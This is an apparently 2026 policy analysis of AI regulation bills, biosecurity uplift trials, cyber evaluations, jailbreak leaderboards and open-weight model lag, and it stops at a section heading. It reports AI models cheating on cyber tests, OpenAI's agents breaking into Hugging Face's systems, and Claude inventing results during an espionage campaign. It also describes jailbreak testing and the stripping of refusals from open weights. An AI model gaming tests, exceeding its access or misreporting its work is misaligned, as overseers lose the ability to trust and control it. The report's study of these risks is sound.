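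Compliance costs could worsen the concentration. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would require an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the audits cost, for example, $4 million a year, that would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 8 percent for one with $50 million.

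The draft's $500 million revenue threshold largely answers the complaint about audit costs. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also argues that FRONTIER would create a market for independent verification and move some safety expertise out of the large companies. But a revenue threshold doesn't help a start-up that builds its product on a large developer's open-weight model, because the start-up would lose the model if a law stopped the developer from publishing it.

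Some people who worry about national security share this concern. At the hearing Hendrix transcribed, Representative Andy Ogles warned that developers around the world were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were free and good enough for most work. He wanted capable American models as an alternative.

Congress could amend the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release to exempt any open-weight model that scores below a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities. The case against a wider exemption is that nobody can recall a published model. The order's framework for vetted access would need published criteria for choosing trusted partners, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. The Brennan Center would go further and have Congress establish an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. That would reduce political favoritism, but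 Guariglia would still object, because he thinks companies should be able to release models without asking permission.

### Research without broad rules

At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power on April 16, 2026, held jointly by two subcommittees, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone there thought the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, told lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to AP. He still wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research," because people need to know much more about how the models work.

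Atkinson's written points in ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) concern what the United States would lose by falling behind. If productivity grew 1 percentage point faster each year, the economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and annual deficits would be $640 billion lower. Atkinson sees public fear as an obstacle to this. About 42 percent of Americans expect AI to have more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expect the opposite. If China wins the AI race, he argues, it will gain economic leverage over the United States and probably better weapons. These points explain his priorities, but they don't mention any particular guardrail or bill, so it remains unclear which rules he would accept.

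The 22 percent figure is compound growth over 20 years (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22) and assumes that AI adds a full percentage point to growth every year, which is far from certain. Even on that assumption, a single three-month delay would make the economy of 2045 only about 0.25 percent smaller. That is a lot of money, but it is small compared with the total gain. A rule that slowed growth every year would cost far more. Atkinson's argument is therefore weak against a short review of a few frontier models and much stronger against a plan like Representative Jayapal's, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter.

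Competition with China can also be a reason to regulate. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, told the same roundtable that the United States could lose its edge if Congress failed to act on important national security concerns. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, welcomed the June order but called voluntary frameworks "not enough" (*FLI President on White House Executive Order*, 2026).

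The June draft already contains some of what Atkinson wants. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029 and create a program to test AI systems. To satisfy people who share his doubts, Congress could keep the research money and drop the compulsory audits. As a compromise, it could keep the draft's three-year limit, after which the audit and disclosure duties lapse unless Congress renews them. By then, lawmakers would have more evidence about the danger, though companies might put off serious investment, hoping the rules would expire.

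### Resilience instead of limits on access

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, but they think the main defenses belong outside the model. Whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a phisher may use AI to read public profiles, choose targets and write persuasive emails. A marketing department does much the same, so a model that refuses to write such emails in order to stop criminals also obstructs marketers.

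A developer could give a model more information, such as the user's search history, to help it judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs. It would also create another collection of personal data for someone to steal. They prefer to counter phishing with email filters and browser warnings, and biological weapons with controls on materials and DNA orders.

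Their argument is convincing for phishing, but they also say that the weakness of model-level protection is inherent and unlikely to be fixable. Anthropic's later results with classifiers are evidence against that, since testers found only one serious weakness in the final system. Biology also differs from phishing because a request to make a virus more transmissible reveals much more about its possible use than a request for a persuasive email does.

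In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two authors answered the journalist Derek Thompson. He agrees with them that AI has been slow to affect jobs, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions. They propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
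- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

By these criteria, the June export restriction on Anthropic's models was extraordinary in all three ways. MONITOR would meet the first two criteria but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. FRONTIER's power to suspend development is less precautionary because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls modest and voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. The June executive order also directs the government to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). This puts the burden on the attackers.

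The essay uses history to argue for restraint. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software but eventually relented, and encryption later made online banking possible. Programs that automatically find software flaws have long worked on a scale no person could match, yet they remained freely available, and defenders adopted them.

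The comparison with older flaw-finding programs is helpful but incomplete. Those programs mostly found flaws and left people to plan the attack, while today's most capable models can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids in real danger unless someone invests in protecting them.

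They blame the lack of investment on the way government works. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions are also morally satisfying because they fall on the companies that create the risk.

A broader objection is that the past may be a poor guide. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their own recommendations, such as promoting open models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. One can support resilience without settling this dispute. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), for example, makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy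 while allowing for much more advanced systems.

To meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, Congress would have to remove the provisions in MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act that allow releases to be blocked. FRONTIER would need less change, because Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and other transparency rules. Congress would mainly have to drop the commerce secretary's power to suspend development and add money for hospitals, schools and utilities. Without that money, the change would remove a protection without replacing it.

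### Fraud, sexual imagery and military use

The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thinks the debate gives too much attention to speculative catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that since its first version, Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much on future disasters and too little on harm from existing AI. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes, for example.

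The June draft shows how a law can miss such harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk has much the same damage and casualty thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill, and the harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A scam that took $2,000 from each of a million people would cost $2 billion, well above the damage threshold, but would probably fall outside the definition because fraud isn't one of the listed causes. A fake sexual image of a teenager would probably fall outside it too, however badly it hurt her.

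Live in the Future reports that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, identified eight kinds of harm that the draft doesn't address, including consumer fraud, deepfake exploitation, biased lending and market concentration. That criticism is too broad on fraud, because the draft would increase criminal penalties for AI-assisted fraud and for using AI to impersonate government officials. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that states could still enforce their laws on child sexual abuse material, civil rights and privacy.

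The draft's limits on state law are harder to defend. They would have overridden parts of a California law that requires watermarks on AI-generated content, which can help people recognize a fake. AI Now and other groups, in a letter published by Check My Ads, asked Congress to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it. The clause overriding state law would therefore have to change, and Representative Trahan's November revision would make much of that change by overriding only weaker state laws.

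Supporters of a narrow bill can reply that different harms need different laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Auditing the largest developers would do little about fake images from small models that people run on their own computers. A bill covering every harm would also give more lawmakers a reason to oppose it. These are good reasons to leave fraud and sexual imagery out of FRONTIER, as long as Congress passes other protections and doesn't stop states from doing so. To cover them in FRONTIER, Congress would have to broaden the definition of catastrophic risk or add separate duties.

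Military use needs a different remedy, because a license to release a model doesn't control what the Pentagon does with it. Khlaaf considers AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings a much greater concern than human extinction. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire worried instead that a model's moral judgments might prevent the American military from using lethal force. Congress could address both concerns by setting limits in the annual defense bill, so that elected officials decide what the military may do, rather than a company or its model. It could require reliability tests, and it could restrict domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic tried to do by contract.

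### Who writes the standards

AI Now's complaint about corporate power is partly about who decides what counts as safe. Its researcher Boyan Milanov describes the industry's calls for regulation as attempts by companies to set their own standards. In an older AI Now article, *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, Sarah Myers West observed that when OpenAI asked for rules on models above a certain threshold, it left out everything it was already selling.

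Khlaaf wants independent oversight and meaningful penalties, like those in aviation and banking. She also says ordinary security engineering would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. If she is right, a mandatory security standard could have prevented the attack without anyone having to settle whether AI threatens human survival.

Developers can fairly reply that they know their systems best and that a standard written without them might be useless, but they could advise on it without having the final say. Under the White House accord, the signatories will adopt minimum standards for their own controls. To meet AI Now's objection, a government body such as CAISI would have to write those standards, and FRONTIER would have to make them binding on developers and require its auditors to apply them.

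## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

Strict guardrails are worth their drawbacks only if AI gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If a chatbot adds little to what a search engine already offers, blocking a virologist's question protects almost nobody. The case for vaccines and software patches depends less on how much AI helps attackers.

### What a good measurement needs

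The internet-only group in an uplift study shows how many people would have succeeded without AI. Researchers should assign people to groups at random so that the most capable people don't all end up in one group. Search engines now show AI summaries above their results, which makes it harder to separate ordinary tools from AI, so careful researchers have to block those summaries too.

The tasks should also resemble an attacker's work. Exam questions are easy to mark, but experts write them in technical language and supply the facts needed to answer. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong.

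A study needs more participants when fewer of them are likely to succeed. Suppose a study compares 75 people who have only the internet with 75 who also have AI, and AI doubles the success rate. If 20 percent succeed with the internet alone, the result is 15 successes against 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If only 4 percent do, the result is 3 against 6, which could easily be luck.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

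*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results show what they might add for an attacker who had bypassed that guardrail. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

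Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

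Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices could complete a task using the internet, the best estimate is that 142 could do so with AI, but anything from 74 to 262 would be consistent with the data. AI could therefore hinder novices or more than double the number who gain a dangerous skill, so the trial neither shows a substantial effect nor rules one out. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

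The AI group did make more partial progress. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

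The trial made the task easier than it would be in a real attack by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so a practiced user might have got more help.

The age of the models matters more. For most of the trial, the participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the newest models.

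The result still surprised experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents forecast success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. They overestimated what novices could do even without AI, which is a reason to discount expert intuition about uplift when no trial supports it.

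### Why computer tests give a different answer

METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices in the trial had access to o3, but nearly all of them still failed to complete the core tasks. They didn't always know how to get good answers from the model or how to act on them.

When the whole task takes place on a computer, novices gain much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so training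 novices to use the models better could increase the uplift even if the models don't improve.

Automation might also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and the leading models matched or exceeded experts. One fairly small model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA in a real laboratory. The study tested models rather than people, and an attacker would need access to such a robot, but the result suggests that the manual work that stopped so many novices in 2025 may not remain an obstacle.

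A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites research concluding that models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. But a novice may not be able to follow accurate guidance, and nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

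### Developers' judgments about skilled users

A state laboratory already has the manual skills and equipment that novices lack, so it may get more out of a model's advice. But it also has its own experts, who may not need the advice. A trial with novices can't show which of these factors matters more.

Developers now give weaker assurances about how much their models could help skilled users. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that the evidence no longer allowed it to say the same of its current models. Anthropic therefore can't rule out meaningful help, which is a weaker claim than having observed it. OpenAI similarly gave Astra a High rating in biology based on tests of the model's knowledge, without a trial of people using it.

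Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that worried it, including the chikungunya application. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers limited the researcher to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In a third, the much newer Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox.

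A scientist would normally need far more than an hour, but a grant application is far from being a weapon, and the proposed research could also help make viruses safer. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and most of the technical details, outsiders can't check its account or judge how much Claude contributed. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat such unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic had good reasons for withholding the information, since it could help an attacker or harm an innocent scientist.

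For biology, the evidence shows that AI helps substantially with computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, 2025 models seem to have helped novices modestly, though the true effect could be zero or quite large. How much 2026 models help skilled teams is unknown. A larger trial with current models would reduce the uncertainty about novices. If 6.6 percent succeeded with the internet alone and AI doubled that rate, researchers would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

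### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Cyberattacks are easier to test because researchers can build a network and let a model attack it without endangering anyone. However, most of these tests have no comparison group, so they measure what the model can do by itself, not how much it helps a particular attacker. A model that completes an attack alone gives a novice a new ability, but it may only save an expert some time.

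The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

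| Model | AISI's report | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No result given |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance about 37 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also saw GPT-5.5's performance as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

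AISI's shorter tests also show rapid progress. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limits.

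### What the simulation leaves out

AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, whereas a real intruder has to find a way in first. The simulated network also had no staff watching for intruders and few of the security tools that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a well-run bank, one alarm might end the attack early. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

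The tests may also understate what models can do. AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for the model to process more text.

Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, models searched online for solutions or attacked the system running the test, which could make them look more capable than they are. Looking up an answer doesn't show that a model can carry out the attack, but breaking into the system running the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face, demonstrates a different skill that an attacker would value.

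Some later tests use real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra completed 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the next level of difficulty, Astra completed 30 percent and Sol 15 percent. These tests partly address the objection that simulations are artificial. However, Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, which suggests that good defenses still matter.

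### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks show what AI does when defenders are present, but investigators see only part of what happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of the attack on about 30 organizations. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

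Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If people do only 10 to 20 percent, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If checking its claims took another 10 percent of the original effort, people would be doing 20 to 30 percent of the work, and the team could attack only about three to five times as many targets.

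Everything publicly known about the successful intrusions comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The company's report doesn't name the victims, include technical traces that other security teams could look for, or give the evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state. AI CERTs, a company that sells certifications, mentions researchers who urge caution because there is little independent validation.

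The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work is the most doubtful part of the account. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so if the attackers also worked by hand or with other tools, Claude's true share was smaller. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so AI seems to have added speed and scale more than new techniques.

### Google's report of an AI-built exploit

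In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computer systems. The exploit bypassed the program's two-factor authentication. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but mistakes in implementing it probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the program's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a patch.

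The patch is good evidence that the flaw was real. Google itself concluded, with high confidence, that AI helped exploit it. This conclusion is hard for outsiders to test because Google did not name the program (HotHardware, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*). Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, but it did not identify the model they used (Expert Insights, *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign*, 2026).

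Not knowing which model the criminals used matters for policy, because better guardrails might have stopped them if they used a commercial service, but not if they ran an open-weight model. The case also doesn't show that they needed AI, because skilled criminals found previously unknown flaws long before these models existed.

### How far the methods have spread

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that methods like those of the 2025 campaign had spread from a state-sponsored group to criminals and lone individuals. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

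Outside evidence is somewhat better for the Russian case. Anthropic published technical traces, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic is still the main source on how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI systems rather than for their technical skill. If that is right, the difficulty of learning to hack offers less protection than it used to, because organizing AI agents is probably easier to learn. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so skilled attackers who hid their purpose better or used other companies' models would be missing.

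The evidence that AI helps attackers is considerably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Models can complete long attacks on weakly defended networks, and real attackers already use AI to work faster and reach more victims. No trial has measured how much better these attackers do than similar ones without AI, so any specific multiple is a guess. The evidence is also much weaker for well-defended targets. AI therefore probably adds the most danger for organizations like small hospitals and water utilities, whose networks most resemble the ones that models have taken over in tests.

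## How long guardrails can hold dangerous capabilities back

A guardrail on Claude protects a small hospital only while attackers can't get the same help from another model. Supporters of guardrails and supporters of countermeasures disagree mainly about how long that protection lasts. If it lasts for years, strict guardrails can prevent many attacks and give hospitals time to replace their old equipment. If it lasts for months, guardrails mostly give defenders time to prepare, which helps little if they don't use it.

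An attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to a commercial model with weaker guardrails, or download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails altogether.

### Guardrails at four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested how well the leading models of four companies resisted jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 that experts had put together, with requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these fields.

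| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the experts' 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

The researchers estimated a minimum cost for the two models that never failed. They report that costs across the four models differ by a factor of more than 100, which puts the minimum for the most resistant model above $5,800. A ransomware gang could easily afford that minimum, though the true cost may be far higher.

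The evidence against Grok and Gemini is firmer than the evidence in favor of Claude and GPT, because one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, while 1,000 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tests also left out potentially more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

Based on this work, FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that no well-known or easily found jailbreak should reliably get a model to help with a cyberattack or a mass-casualty weapon. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failure would show that its developer hasn't adopted defenses that competitors already use and have described publicly. xAI's record suggests that developers can fix these weaknesses. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although the newer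 model did no better in the other fields.

The comparison is a reason not to leave guardrails to each company, since attackers blocked by strict ones at Anthropic and OpenAI may switch to Google or xAI. But this is the easier of the two workarounds to prevent, because every developer of a commercial model still controls it and can copy its competitors' defenses. A law could require developers to do so.

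### Why guardrails come off open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's classifiers and account checks no longer cover copies that other people run. The model's refusal training remains, but users can change the weights it depends on. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

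In June 2025, Clark told Congress about Anthropic's tests of R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models answered about half of the questions. R1-0528 was also less capable in this area, scoring about 22 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and obtaining pandemic pathogens, compared with over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.

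Chinese models have since become far more capable, and some refuse more often. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

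In July, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, show that a good refusal rate offers little protection once the weights are public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the published version refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. After Anthropic altered the model to stop it refusing, the rate fell to 6 percent of requests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants more regulation, but the result fits CAISI's warning that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The main practical obstacle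 is hardware, because GLM-5.3 needs so much computing power that a lone attacker would probably have to rent servers.

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if American law made review compulsory, it would have little power over a company that publishes its weights from Beijing.

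### How far open-weight models lag behind

Nobody can keep guardrails on a published model, so they largely stop protecting against a capability once an open-weight model acquires it. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, whose weights are private, by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on UK AISI's short cyber tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the institute's long simulated attacks.

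Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. One is based on an index of general capability and another on cyber tests. The table lists them with other estimates from 2026.

| Source | Date | Capability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 months |
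| UK AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore Consensus | July | Varies | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, while Epoch found the opposite, so small differences between these estimates mean little. The estimates could also be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, writes that open models can look strong on tests but sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

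UK AISI estimated the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its own measure the lag has shortened. It warned in July that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

They have since come close. By July, Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts, though it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In Anthropic's later tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. In a Japanese government test published in October, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

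The lag is longer for attackers with little money. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The lag in biology is much less certain, because UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities and cautions against applying its estimate to other capabilities.

### Toner's argument that the lag is time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that she expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, so only a few companies can do it. But once a model can do something, such as help a novice attack a power grid, reproducing that ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

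Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because a bomb still requires enriched uranium. Toner imagines what would happen if the amount needed kept shrinking. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She expects permanent limits on AI access to become similarly invasive and to fail anyway. In its essay on extraordinary interventions, the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear controls required a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

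Toner therefore calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into security software, extend DNA screening and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They expected controls on the spread of AI to become less practical as more companies built advanced models, and noted that such controls obstruct beneficial uses.

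Toner still supports keeping the most capable models private for a while, because this lengthens the buffer. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning. Her argument does not cover models that escape human control.

Supporters of strict guardrails can reply that defenders often waste the time guardrails give them. Hospitals have known for years that their old systems are vulnerable, but many still use them. A restriction that works for six months may protect patients better than defenses that hospitals don't install.

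Supporters of open models answer that the models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument applies much better to a technology company with its own engineers than to a hospital.

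### Illustration: a defense that takes 12 months

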